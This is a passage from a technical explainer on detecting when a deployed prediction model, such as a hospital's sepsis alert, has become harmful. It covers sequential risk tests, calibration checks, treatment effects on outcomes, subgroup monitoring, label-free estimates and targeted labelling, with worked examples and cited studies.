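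A more principled approach is to test a weaker hypothesis. For example, the hospital could test whether the data keep the same distribution when only patients from the same hour of different days are swapped, rather than under every reordering. Lardy and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Anytime-Valid Tests of Group Invariance through Conformal Prediction*, construct conformal test martingales for hypotheses that the data keep the same distribution under a chosen set of transformations. In principle, the hospital could choose only swaps that preserve its daily and calendar patterns, but it would have to know those patterns in advance and handle returning patients separately in the analysis.

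## Checking error rates and calibration once outcomes are known

An exchangeability test may raise an alarm over harmless daily or seasonal patterns. Once the hospital knows which patients developed sepsis, it can directly test the tolerable-risk hypothesis that the error rate has risen by no more than the tolerance.

### Comparing deployment risk with validation risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas test this hypothesis by comparing two bounds:

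1. The hospital fixes the loss, the tolerance ε and the permitted chance δ of ever raising a false alarm. It splits δ into two parts, usually equal.
2. From the validation stays, it calculates an upper bound U on validation risk. The chance that this bound is too low is at most δ/2.
3. Whenever outcomes arrive, singly or in batches, it updates a lower bound Lₜ on deployment risk. The bound comes from a confidence sequence, so the chance that it is ever too high is at most δ/2.
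4. It raises an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

If the risk stays within the tolerance, then

P(Lₜ > U + ε for some t) ≤ δ.

If both bounds are right, Lₜ is at most the deployment risk, which is at most the validation risk plus ε, which is at most U + ε. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which has probability at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ. The hospital can also set a relative tolerance, such as an alarm when Lₜ > 1.2 × U, or a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 12%, which requires no validation data.

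Because of this caution, the test will almost never catch some harmful shifts. With 100 errors in 1,000 validation stays and δ at 5%, U is about 12%. Adding the tolerance of two percentage points puts the alarm line at about 14%, so a model that errs on 13% of cases has exceeded the tolerance but will probably never cause an alarm. Ten times as much validation data would lower the line to about 12.6%. The table shows roughly how many cases the test needs if the model is failing from its first day and the lower bound is as tight as a well-chosen bet can make it.

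| True error rate | 1,000 validation stays (line at 14%) | 10,000 validation stays (line at 12.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | no alarm expected | more than 50,000 |
| 15% | 9,100 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 270 | 170 |

A large jump is easy to detect either way, but for a moderate one, the size of the validation set matters more than anything the hospital can do after deployment.

The loss has to be bounded, meaning that no single case's loss can exceed some fixed number. The error rate is bounded, and so is the hospital's weighted loss, which never exceeds 10. The logarithmic loss, a common choice for probabilities, is unbounded. It equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what then happened, so a sepsis patient scored at 0.1% has a loss of 6.9, and one scored at zero has an infinite loss. A few such patients could dominate the true average and still be absent from the first thousand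 cases, so no finite sample can bound the risk without further assumptions.

The test also assumes that cases are independent, though they don't all have to come from the same distribution. If the distribution keeps changing, the lower bound applies to the average risk over all cases since monitoring began.

### Which shifts turned out to be harmful

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits, then tried the method on digits they had altered, for example by blurring them, drawing a zigzag across them or shifting them within the frame. They set the tolerance at 10 percentage points of error. Over 50 runs, only the shifted digits consistently caused an alarm. To a person, shifting a digit is arguably the mildest of these changes, so looking at the data is a poor guide to which changes will make a model less accurate.

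A second experiment used small colour photographs with three levels of artificial fog. For each photograph, the model returned a set of candidate labels, tuned to omit the true label at most 10% of the time. With a tolerance of five percentage points, only the densest fog was consistently harmful. When the researchers tuned the sets to a 5% miss rate, the sets became larger and the fog was less harmful. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on both the shift and how cautiously the operator has set up the model.

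The same researchers simulated two slow drifts to show that exchangeability tests don't measure whether a drift harms the model. In the first, one of two classes grew from 10% to 45% of cases, which barely affected the model. In the second, it grew from 50% to 85%, and the model performed substantially worse than in validation. Conformal test martingales behaved much the same in both, even though their strangeness scores used the true labels, because they measure departure from earlier data and the two drifts moved equally far from their starting points.

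These experiments support the method's central claim, but under easy conditions. The corruptions were artificial and every label arrived at once.

### How a good record hides a failure

Suppose the sepsis model has handled 10,000 stays with an error rate of 10%, and the rate then jumps to 20%. After n more stays, the average error rate since launch is

(10,000 × 10% + n × 20%) / (10,000 + n).

The average reaches 12% when n is 2,500 stays, the alarm line at 14% when n is about 6,700, and 15% only when n is 10,000, which takes 50 weeks at 200 stays a week. The lower bound crosses the alarm line even later because it lies below the average. If the good record were twice as long, all of these delays would double.

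The hospital tested the wrong hypothesis. It tested whether the average since launch is within the tolerance, which remains true for the first 2,500 stays after the jump, so the false-alarm guarantee is not at fault. But last year's good results do not help next week's patients. Testing the average since launch is still common. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for example, defines its target as the average risk over all time steps so far.

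Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test a stricter hypothesis, that every single case has an expected loss of at most a fixed limit r, given everything that came before. The gambler's wealth after t cases is the product of the factors

1 + λᵢ(zᵢ − r),

where zᵢ is the loss on case i, between 0 and 1, and λᵢ is the size of the bet. With r at 12% and λ at 0.76, these are the multipliers of 1.67 and 0.91 from the earlier bet against an error rate of 12%. The method allows any kind of shift and does not need independent cases.

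A long good record still slows the test down. Timans and colleagues set each bet from the average loss so far and bet nothing while that average is below the limit, so after 10,000 good stays, the test would bet nothing on the first 2,500 bad ones. In their analysis, the worst-case delay grows in proportion to the length of the good period.

One remedy is a sliding window, which uses only the most recent cases. If the window is used only to set the size of each bet, the guarantee still holds, because the gambler still bets before seeing the outcome. If the monitor also discards old losses, Ville's inequality no longer applies to the wealth, and Timans and colleagues warn that short windows make false alarms more likely.

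A longer window can detect smaller rises in the error rate, but it takes longer to detect large ones. Suppose the hospital raises an alarm when the error rate within the window is three standard errors above 12%. For a window of 200 stays, that limit is 18.9%. A jump from 10% to 20% reaches it after about 180 stays, but at an error rate of 15% only about 7% of windows exceed it. For a window of 2,000 stays, the limit is 14.2%. The jump to 20% is then detected after about 840 stays, and a rise to 15% after about 1,670.

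The hospital can instead start a new gambler with the same stake at every case, as in the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. With bets against 12% and one false alarm a year on average, this detects a jump to 20% in about 360 stays, however long the model has worked well. Shekhar and Ramdas apply their backward confidence sequences to the same problem and raise an alarm when the lower bound on recent risk exceeds the upper bound on the old risk. The delay does not grow with the time the model has worked well, but it grows with the inverse square of the rise, so a rise half as large takes about four times as long to detect. As described, the method reacts to any rise, so a hospital would have to add its tolerance to the bound on the old risk.

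Both remedies occasionally raise false alarms, but that is acceptable if the first response is a chart review and the alternative is months with twice as many errors.

Timans and colleagues tested their monitor on a stream in which images of house numbers gradually replaced images of the everyday objects the classifier knew, on satellite images from the years after training, and on records of a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. The plain average loss followed the true risk well but raised too many false alarms. Among the monitors with a guarantee, the betting method had the shortest detection delays.

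They also ran a separate monitor for every possible decision cut-off. A hospital could do the same for its alert cut-off, because the probabilities in its log show which alerts each cut-off would have produced. But the guarantee applies to each cut-off separately, so it does not cover a hospital that keeps switching to whichever cut-off has not yet failed.

### When the vendor replaces the model

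Vendors update their models, and a limit derived from version 2.1 is not guaranteed to hold for version 2.2. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) shows how one monitor can continue across such changes. The operator first chooses the new version, and only then collects fresh labelled cases and uses them to calculate an upper bound on that version's miss rate. The gambler keeps the wealth from the old version and bets against the new bound from then on.

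Each bound has some chance of being wrong, and these chances add up. With 100 updates and a 5% chance each time, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one bound is wrong if the errors were independent. Dubey and Huo therefore divide one total error budget among all the attempts, including any that the operator discards. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most that budget plus the 1/threshold from Ville's inequality.

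The monitor was tested on a question-answering service that returns a set of candidate answers, where a miss is a set without the true answer. In replays of stored scores, it raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 harmful cases and in none of the 222 harmless ones. Fresh labels are the main expense. In one setting, 100 labelled questions and a target miss rate of 10% gave an upper bound of 17.5% on the miss rate, so a lot of harm could go undetected.

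### Whether the probabilities still mean what they did

A model's error rate can stay the same while its probabilities become misleading. If patients given a 20% risk of sepsis now develop it 35% of the time, alerts set to trigger at 30% may be no less accurate, but a doctor who relies on the 20% figure will underestimate the danger.

The simplest fix is to change the loss. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. It lies between 0 and 1, so it fits the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. Its expected value splits into three parts:

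calibration error − sharpness + variance of the outcome.

The Brier score depends on calibration, sharpness, and the variance of the outcome. Sharpness measures how much the true sepsis rate differs between patients with different model scores. When a bad winter doubles the sepsis rate from 5% to 10%, the variance of the outcome rises from 0.0475 to 0.09, so the Brier score can rise substantially even if every probability is still accurate.

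Farran's PITMonitor checks calibration alone, and suits models that assign probabilities across a range of outcomes. Suppose a model predicts the length of a patient's stay as a normal distribution with a mean of six days and a standard deviation of two, and the patient stays for eight. The model gave a shorter stay a probability of 84%, so the outcome's probability integral transform (PIT) is 0.84. For a calibrated model, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model is overconfident, too many fall near 0 or 1.

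PITMonitor ranks each position among the earlier ones and bets that the ranks are uneven. This tests whether the pattern of positions has changed, so a model that has always been overconfident causes no alarm. An improvement in calibration can cause an alarm, and staff have to look at a histogram of the positions to see whether calibration got better or worse. The hospital should therefore check calibration properly at validation before relying on this kind of monitor. For a yes-or-no outcome such as sepsis, the hospital would also need a randomised version of the position.

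Farran simulated 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it, and compared PITMonitor with seven detectors from a standard software library. The table gives the results for PITMonitor and ADWIN, the strongest of the seven.

| Monitor | False alarms before the change | Mean delay, sudden change | Mean delay, gradual change | Mean delay, local change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
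| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |

Both detected the change in every stream where they had not already raised a false alarm. Four of the other detectors raised false alarms on about 90% or more of the streams, but Farran ran them with default settings, and some tuning would probably have helped.

ADWIN did better on every measure, but PITMonitor's 5% limit on false alarms holds for a stream of any length, whereas ADWIN's 0.9% rate was measured only over 2,500 cases of one artificial dataset. PITMonitor's delay was about three to seven times as long, or 17 times for local change. Whether the guarantee is worth that delay depends on how long the monitor will run unattended.

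The local change affected only some kinds of input at first and spread to more in stages. While most cases are unaffected, the overall pattern of positions hardly moves, so evidence builds up slowly. PITMonitor also estimates when a change began, but in a similar staged test its estimate was closer to the strongest stage than to the start in 9,629 of 10,000 runs. A new treatment for kidney patients at a hospital could cause this kind of change, and those patients would be receiving poor predictions long before the alarm.

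### Whether the current decision is still good enough

In the bad winter, the sepsis model's weighted loss rises from 0.28 to 0.48 per stay, which would count as harmful under a risk test. But the model is still much better than never raising an alert, which would now give a loss of 1.00 per stay, or alerting on every patient, which would give 0.90. The loss can also stay level when a different alert cut-off would now do far better.

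Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, propose to test the gap between the current decision and the best available one. If z₀ is the current decision and f its loss, the gap is

Δ = E[f(z₀)] − min over z of E[f(z)],

with both averages taken over today's conditions, and the hypothesis is that Δ is at most a tolerance τ. Their method, RADAR, works in three steps. It infers from the original decision how its makers weighed competing aims, finds the best decision on half of the recent data, and compares the two decisions on the other half. A hospital that has already decided that a miss is as bad as ten false alerts could skip the inference.

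The researchers tested RADAR on a simulated problem of dividing shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories. In one scenario, demand changed so that a different division would have been better, although the cost of the existing one hardly changed. When the change was strongest, RADAR detected this in 68% of 50 trials, while a test of risk detected it in 4%. In another scenario, the pictures of the products changed but demand for each group did not. A test for any change in the data raised an alarm in every trial, while RADAR did so in 6%.

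They also applied RADAR to Atlanta's police zones, which the city drew in 2011 and replaced in March 2019 after complaints about uneven workloads. On the historical data, RADAR raised its alarm in June 2016. A test for change in the data was above its threshold throughout, so it would have given the police no useful information. The new zones reduced the workload imbalance by 43%, so a better plan existed by 2019, though this does not establish that one was worth adopting in 2016.

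RADAR's guarantees hold only for large samples and only if the assumed form of the loss is right. Zheng and colleagues leave explicit control for repeated looks to future work, so a hospital that ran RADAR weekly would face the false-alarm problem that anytime-valid tests were built to solve. RADAR is more useful as a follow-up than as a routine monitor, because after a risk alarm the hospital can use it to check whether any available alternative would do better before switching the model off.

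### Outcomes that the model has changed

Once a model is in use, its predictions affect the outcomes later used to check them, and none of the tests so far account for this. Take 1,000 stays like those in validation, in which 50 patients would develop sepsis and the model raises alerts for 30 of them. Suppose doctors respond with early antibiotics and prevent 10 of those 30 cases. The log now shows 20 correct alerts and 90 false ones instead of 30 and 80, and the recorded error rate rises from 10% to 11%. If treatment prevented all 30 cases, the recorded rate would be 13%, above what the hospital tolerates, even though the only change was that the alerts led doctors to prevent sepsis.

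Errors can go unrecorded in the same way. If a doctor treats a patient whom the model missed, and the patient never develops sepsis, the log records the lack of an alert as correct.

Researchers call this effect performativity. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) studies it for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors see the prediction and decide whether to book a follow-up appointment. If they tend to book one for high-risk patients, the share of high-risk predictions that come true looks too low, and the share for low-risk predictions looks too high.

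To remove the bias, Feng and colleagues define performance by what would have happened under a given treatment, whether or not the patient received it. Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without the treatment, so the monitor has to estimate the missing one. Feng and colleagues compare three ways to do this.

| Correction | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the treatment and weight patients by the known probabilities | Every patient has some chance of each treatment | Some patients get a treatment their doctor would not have chosen |
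| Estimate the probabilities from records and weight by those | As above, and the records contain everything that guided the doctors | A period of data collection before monitoring can start |
| Check for overconfident predictions, given the treatment received | The records contain everything that guided the doctors, unless treatment is randomised | A result that is harder to interpret |

If high-risk patients have an 80% chance of a follow-up appointment, each one who goes without is given a weight of five, to also represent the four similar patients who had one. This fails when every high-risk patient gets an appointment. Doctors are likely to follow a better model more closely, which leaves fewer high-risk patients without appointments to learn from.

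The overconfidence check needs no weights. For a patient with a predicted risk above 50%, it takes the prediction minus the outcome, and for other patients the outcome minus the prediction. It then subtracts a tolerance. If the predictions are no more extreme than the real risks, the results average zero or less in every group of patients. The check requires a model that predicts risk separately for each treatment, which many commercial models do not do.

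In simulations with a sudden shift at case 500, the uncorrected monitor was the fastest to detect a shift that affected all patients, mainly because its figures had already dropped when the model went into use. It was among the slowest in some other settings. The overconfidence check consistently had the most power of the corrected methods. Randomising helped when the shift affected the treatment that doctors rarely chose, but slowed detection when it affected the usual one. Every simulated stream contained a real shift, so the simulations compare detection speed but not false alarm rates.

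For sepsis, a hospital can hardly withhold antibiotics at random. It could estimate each patient's probability of treatment from its records, but doctors also react to things the records omit, such as how ill a patient looks. A partial solution is to score the model against something that treatment affects less, such as a reviewer's judgement of whether the patient had a serious infection when the alert went off. This takes time and introduces the reviewer's errors.

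### Harm that the average hides

Suppose 60% of the hospital's patients are under 65, and the model's error rate falls from 10% to 7% for them but rises from 10% to 16% for everyone else. The overall rate is then 10.6%, which is well within the tolerance, so a monitor that tracks only the average will not raise an alarm.

The hospital can run one monitor per group and divide the gambler's stake among them, which keeps the overall limit on false alarms. Dividing the stake delays detection only modestly. With a 1% limit, a bet against an error rate of 12% needs about 660 older patients to detect a rate of 16%. This rises to about 760 patients if two groups share the stake, and about 990 if ten do. At 80 older patients a week, detection takes roughly eight, ten and twelve weeks respectively.

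Monitoring is hardest for small groups. A group that makes up 4% of patients has eight stays a week, so collecting 990 cases would take more than two years. Such a group also has little validation data. If the model erred on 4 of the group's 40 validation stays, the upper bound on its validation risk for that group would be about 24%, even before correcting for the number of groups. Adding the tolerance puts the alarm line at 26%, so the error rate could more than double from 10% without crossing it.

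Feng and colleagues note that collecting enough data on every group may delay a model's release, and that the groups a hospital chooses may not match the patients who are harmed. They simulated a shift within a group that the monitor tracked and another within a group that it did not. Neither the average nor the subgroup monitor was always faster. The overconfidence check did best in both situations, and its advantage tended to be larger when the harm was smaller or affected fewer patients. The check does well because it is strict, so an alarm may come from a small group for which the model was badly calibrated from the start.

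## Estimating harm when outcomes are late or missing

Sepsis labels take about nine days to reach the hospital's log, but other outcomes take much longer. A bank may wait months for customers to report fraud, and the labels for a model that predicts five-year survival take five years to complete. Until then, there is a hard limit on how much we can learn about a model's errors from its inputs and scores.

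### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Suppose next month's patients have the same mix of measurements as the validation patients, and the model again raises 110 alerts in 1,000 stays, 80 of them false. If nothing has changed, 20 of the 890 patients without alerts have sepsis, and the error rate is 10%. But if a new infection that barely affects the routine measurements has spread, 80 of the 890 could have sepsis, which would raise the error rate to 16%.

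The inputs have the same distribution in both worlds, and so do the scores, because the model calculates them from the inputs. A label-free monitor uses only the inputs and scores, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in either world. If the hospital limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%, the monitor has at most a 1% chance of detecting the new infection, regardless of how many patients it observes or which algorithm it uses.

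The same problem arises when the inputs do change, because the link between inputs and outcomes can change at the same time. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) cites the general result that nobody can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data without an assumption about the shift. Unlabelled data cannot confirm that assumption either. Dolin and colleagues make this point about the most common assumption, which is that the link between inputs and outcomes has stayed the same.

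Information from outside the model's inputs can overcome this limit. Doctors see patients directly, so if they start giving antibiotics to many patients for whom the model raised no alert, the model may be missing cases. Solozobov lists overrides, complaints and manual reviews among the possible substitutes for labels but does not test them. These signals tend to arrive late, and a new hospital policy or a staff shortage can also change them.

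### Reweighting known errors

The simplest label-free estimate assumes that the model is as accurate as before for each kind of patient, and that only the mix of patients has changed. Suppose the model errs on 20% of patients over 80 and 7.5% of younger ones. In validation, a fifth of patients were over 80, so the overall error rate was 10%. If half of the new patients are over 80, the expected error rate is about 13.8%, which exceeds the hospital's tolerance.

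This is importance weighting, the reweighting that WATCH uses, applied here to estimate risk. In the new infection example, the estimate would stay at 10% while the true rate was 16%. A faulty instrument can also make the estimate wrong, because its readings look as if they come from a new kind of patient. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on label-free estimates has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change comes from. It studies what happens when the population and the data quality change together.

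### Predicting where the model errs

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Their method adapts the labelled risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas:

1. The second model learns from labelled cases to predict, from the inputs alone, how large the first model's error will be.
2. On other labelled cases, the analyst chooses two cut-offs. One separates high true errors from low ones, and the other sets the predicted error above which a case gets a flag. The analyst considers only pairs of cut-offs for which at most 20% of flags are false, meaning that they fall on low-error cases. From these, the analyst picks the pair that flags the largest share of high-error cases.
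3. In deployment, the second model flags cases as they arrive, and a confidence sequence gives a lower bound on the share with a flag.
4. The monitor subtracts the share of false flags found in the labelled data, with a margin for uncertainty. It raises an alarm if the remainder exceeds an upper bound on the old share of high errors by more than the tolerance.

The second model can be quite inaccurate, as long as it ranks most high-error cases above most low-error ones.

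The guarantee against false alarms depends on the paper's Assumption 4.1, that at every point in deployment, false flags make up no larger a share of all cases so far than they did in the original distribution. Suppose the second model flagged 80 of 1,000 validation stays, 64 correctly and 16 falsely. Later it flags 160 in 1,000. The monitor subtracts 16 and, ignoring the margins, gives a lower bound of 144 errors by the monitored model. If the new flags were mostly for frail patients whom the monitored model handles well, only 70 of the 160 might be errors, and the alarm would be false.

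The assumption can also fail when an alarm is justified. If the flags are as accurate as before, 128 of the 160 are errors and 32 are false, twice the old share of false flags. Amoukou and colleagues checked the assumption against true labels and found that it held for only about half of their shifts. In the other half, the excess was often below one percentage point. They consider that small, but it could use up half of the hospital's two-point tolerance.

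Assumption 4.1 limits false alarms but does not ensure that the monitor detects anything. In the world with the new infection, the assumption holds, but the monitor never raises an alarm because the second model flags no additional patients.

### Results of the error predictor

Amoukou and colleagues compared their method with a simple plug-in that feeds the predicted errors directly into the labelled test. They used the more sensitive of their method's two versions, which tracks only the high errors that the second model can flag.

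| Shifts | Method | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Calibrated flags | 83% | 11% |
| Synthetic | Plug-in | 67% | 41% |
| US census data | Calibrated flags | 48% | 1.9% |
| US census data | Plug-in | 1% | 19% |

For the synthetic shifts, the researchers used four datasets, on house prices, bike hire, credit and health. They left most cases of one kind out of the training data, then gradually brought them back in deployment. This setup suits the method because the harm comes from a recognisable group on which the model performs poorly. The second models explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, so the results support the idea that a rough ranking is enough.

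The table's comparison with the plug-in is uneven because the two detection rates cover different sets of shifts. A synthetic shift counted as harmful for a method if the same test would have raised an alarm with true labels. By this standard, 2,971 of the 7,273 shifts were harmful for the calibrated flags and 1,218 for the plug-in.

The census experiment is closer to real use. The researchers trained a model for each state on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and to data from 2014 to 2018. Alarms came about 430 cases after the shift on average, and nearly all were correct, but the method missed about half of the harmful shifts. Any increase in error counted as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been trivial. Even so, a hospital using this monitor should take an alarm seriously, but the absence of one is little reassurance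 that the model still works well.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Confidence-based methods estimate the error rate from the model's own probabilities, so they need no second model. If those probabilities are calibrated, a patient with a predicted risk of 20% and no alert has a 20% chance of being a missed case. Averaging the chance of error over all patients gives the estimated error rate. This assumes that the probabilities stay calibrated for new patients.

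This can go wrong in the bad winter, when the sepsis rate doubles. Suppose the hospital still uses the rates from validation, giving every patient with an alert a 27% risk of sepsis and every other patient a 2.2% risk. The estimated error rate is 11.8%, close to the true 11.6%, but only because the hospital overestimates false alerts and underestimates misses by similar amounts. Per 1,000 stays, the estimate is 99 false alerts and 19 misses, while the true numbers are 76 and 40. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alert, the estimated loss is 0.29 per stay, barely above the 0.28 in validation, while the true loss is 0.48.

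Better calibration before deployment only partly helps. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each class separately, because neural networks tend to be overconfident and a rare class often makes this worse. But according to *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), many calibration methods do not reliably keep confidence in line with accuracy once the data shift.

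Koebler, Decker and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention*, measured the error of several accuracy estimates during gradual shifts. One method adjusts the old accuracy by the change in average confidence. Another finds the confidence level where the share of old cases above it equals the old accuracy, then uses the share of new cases above that level as the estimate. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

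| Estimate | Digits rotated by up to 180° | Photographs, mean of seven shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 49.3 | 9.5 |
| Change in average confidence | 51.8 | 9.5 |
| Confidence cut-off | 48.4 | 6.6 |
| Importance weighting | 62.8 | 9.6 |
| Labels traced step by step | 9.9 | 5.4 |

Rotation breaks the assumptions behind the first four estimates because it changes what an image means. For example, an upside-down 6 looks like a 9. Even on the photographs, the average errors of these estimates were several times the hospital's tolerance.

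The last method, the researchers' own, matches each new case to similar cases from the previous period, matches those to the period before, and so on back to the labelled data. It then carries the labels forward to the new cases. It assumes that similar cases in neighbouring periods have similar outcomes, which is plausible for slow changes but not for sudden ones.

The researchers also tried the tracing method on a model that predicted gender from US school portraits. They trained the model on portraits from 1930 to 1934 and measured its accuracy on later ones, up to 2013. Accuracy was steady until 1966 and then fell sharply, probably in part because boys' hairstyles had come to resemble those of girls in the 1930s. Only the tracing method followed the fall, and it needed new labels to follow the later recovery.

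### Disagreement between models

Several models can fit the old data equally well and still make different predictions on new data. Disagreement-based monitors use such disagreement as a warning sign. Detectron, a 2023 method, trains a new classifier to agree with the deployed model on old cases and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones, then raises an alarm if the rate of disagreement is unusually high.

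Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) avoid this retraining with D3M, a method described in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. D3M gives the deployed model a final layer that can be sampled to produce many plausible variants. For each batch of ordinary cases, it records the highest rate at which any variant disagrees with the model's main prediction. In deployment, it raises an alarm if a new batch's highest disagreement rate exceeds the 90th percentile of the recorded rates, which gives a 10% false-alarm rate per batch.

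The theory behind D3M assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels is the same in training and deployment, which excludes concept shift. It also requires the rise in disagreement to be large compared with the size of the shift. Because the method needs a special final layer, a hospital can't add it to a proprietary model.

The researchers tested both methods on small batches from shifts known to reduce accuracy. The table shows how often each method detected the shift in heart disease data and in images of lymph-node tissue.

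| Cases in the batch | Heart disease, D3M | Heart disease, Detectron | Tissue images, D3M | Tissue images, Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 24% | 89% | 97% |
| 20 | 25% | 57% | 93% | 100% |
| 50 | 69% | 82% | 99% | 96% |

Detecting a shift from 10 or 20 unlabelled cases is impressive, but D3M's results on heart disease had a standard deviation of up to 33 percentage points across runs. The table also does not cover false alarms. D3M raised few false alarms on hospital records, where the accuracy of a model of 14-day mortality stayed about the same over several years.

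Detectron did much worse on false alarms when Amoukou and colleagues tested it on health-survey data. With batches of 1,000 cases and no shift, it raised an alarm in 1,493 of 1,700 tests. With larger batches that included shifted cases, it detected 96% to 98% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues' own method detected 40% to 74% of harmful shifts, depending on batch size, and 2% to 4% of its alarms were false.

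Disagreement between classifiers can cause a false alarm even when the deployed model is perfect. Suppose the new patients are unlike the old ones but still easy for the model. Another classifier can fit the old data well and still disagree with the model about all of the new patients, because the old data don't show how to classify them. The disagreement is therefore not evidence that the model is wrong.

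Confidence and agreement also share a weakness. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that existing methods take all their evidence from the model under test, whose outputs become less trustworthy under a shift. It proposes adding evidence from a separate, more general model. This should help when the two models make different mistakes, but it can't overcome the basic limit, because the second model has no outcome data either.

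### Buying labels for a random sample

When outcomes are late or missing, the practical solution is to pay for some cases to be labelled. If a doctor reviews 50 randomly chosen stays a week, the hospital can use those stays for any test that requires labels. Detection takes about four times as long when only a quarter of the stays are labelled. The betting test of a 12% error rate needs about 178 cases to detect a rate of 20%, so it would take about three and a half weeks instead of one.

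In return, the hospital no longer has to assume anything about how inputs relate to outcomes, because the sample reflects their current relationship. It does have to trust the reviewer's judgement. A reviewer also cannot supply an outcome that has not happened yet, so this method is of little help in checking predictions of five-year survival.

Machine-made labels can reduce the number of true labels needed. In prediction-powered inference, a labelling model guesses the outcome of every case. The analyst uses the few true labels to estimate the average error of the guesses, then corrects the overall estimate by that amount. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* applies this method to the risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The false-alarm guarantee holds however bad the guesses are, provided the true labels come from a random sample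 of the same stream.

In the experiments, one true label and 15 unlabelled cases arrived at each step. On images with increasing noise, the risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the test with true labels alone at about step 800, while a label-free monitor raised none during the experiment. When the deployed system was a language model that answered questions, the risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, or about step 450 with the strongest labelling model, and the test with true labels alone raised one at about step 530. These gains are useful but modest, and most of the protection comes from the true labels.

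### Aiming the labels without biasing the estimate

The hospital can learn more from each review if it reviews a larger share of the stays where it expects errors. Suppose 20 of a week's 200 stays look risky. The hospital reviews each of these with probability 1/2 and each of the other 180 with probability 1/9, for about 30 reviews in total. The doctor finds 5 errors in the 10 risky stays reviewed and 1 in the 20 others reviewed.

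The raw error rate is 6 out of 30, or 20%, which is far too high because risky stays are overrepresented. To correct this, the hospital divides each error by the probability of reviewing that stay, so an error in a risky stay counts as 2 and an error in any other stay counts as 9. The total is 5 × 2 + 1 × 9 = 19 errors in 200 stays, or 9.5%.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give a general formula that also uses machine guesses. Applied to the error rate, it is

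(1/n) × Σ [gᵢ + (eᵢ − gᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ],

where gᵢ is the guess whether the model erred on case i, eᵢ is the truth, πᵢ is the probability of a review, and ξᵢ is 1 if the review took place and 0 if not. Because ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, the guesses cancel out on average. Bad guesses make the estimate noisier but do not bias it.

The correction works only if every case has some chance of review and the hospital sets that chance before it knows the outcome. If staff review only the 30 most suspicious stays, the others have no chance of review, and no weighting can correct the estimate. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that many selection strategies have this flaw. It also recommends storing the selection method with the data, since later models may reuse the labels. The hospital would therefore add a field to its log for the probability of review.

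When the probability of reviewing a case is very small, the method is still right on average, but any one estimate is nearly useless. If the hospital reviewed only one in ninety of the ordinary stays, a single error there would count as 90 errors, and the week's estimate would jump to 50%. Li and colleagues show that targeted sampling can therefore do worse than plain random sampling when the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are poor. This happened when they used a poorly trained model to estimate a presidential candidate's approval from survey data.

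To fix this, they mix the targeted probabilities with uniform ones and use an estimate of the model's errors to choose the proportions. With an equal mix, no case can count for more than twice what it would under plain random sampling. In large samples, the best mix is at least as precise as either method alone, and on the survey data their version beat both. Ma and Candès (2026) address the same weakness in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* by learning a smooth rule that turns uncertainty scores into sampling probabilities.

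A hospital that updates its estimate every week also needs anytime-valid intervals, which stay valid however often the estimate is updated. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that two recent targeted methods, including the mixing method, give intervals that are valid only at a time fixed in advance. It uses a betting approach to turn these intervals into confidence sequences, which are anytime-valid.

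### How evidence ages before labels arrive

Labels that arrive early can be used as a sample to estimate the total number of errors. If 40% of errors usually come to light within ten days, 8 known errors after ten days suggest about 20 in total. Solozobov warns that this estimate becomes unreliable if reporting speeds up or slows down, and that the early cases may not be typical of the rest. For example, a fraud that a customer notices at once differs from one that goes unnoticed for months.

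Koebler and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of their tracing method. The bound grows with every period since the last labels, because each matching step can add its own error. Their system therefore requests labels when its estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. In simulations of 100 steps, it reached similar accuracy with 10 to 15 rounds of labelling when it chose the most uncertain cases and 22 to 35 when it chose at random. But each round labelled half of the current cases, and choosing the most uncertain ones outright doesn't provide the sampling probabilities needed for an unbiased check.

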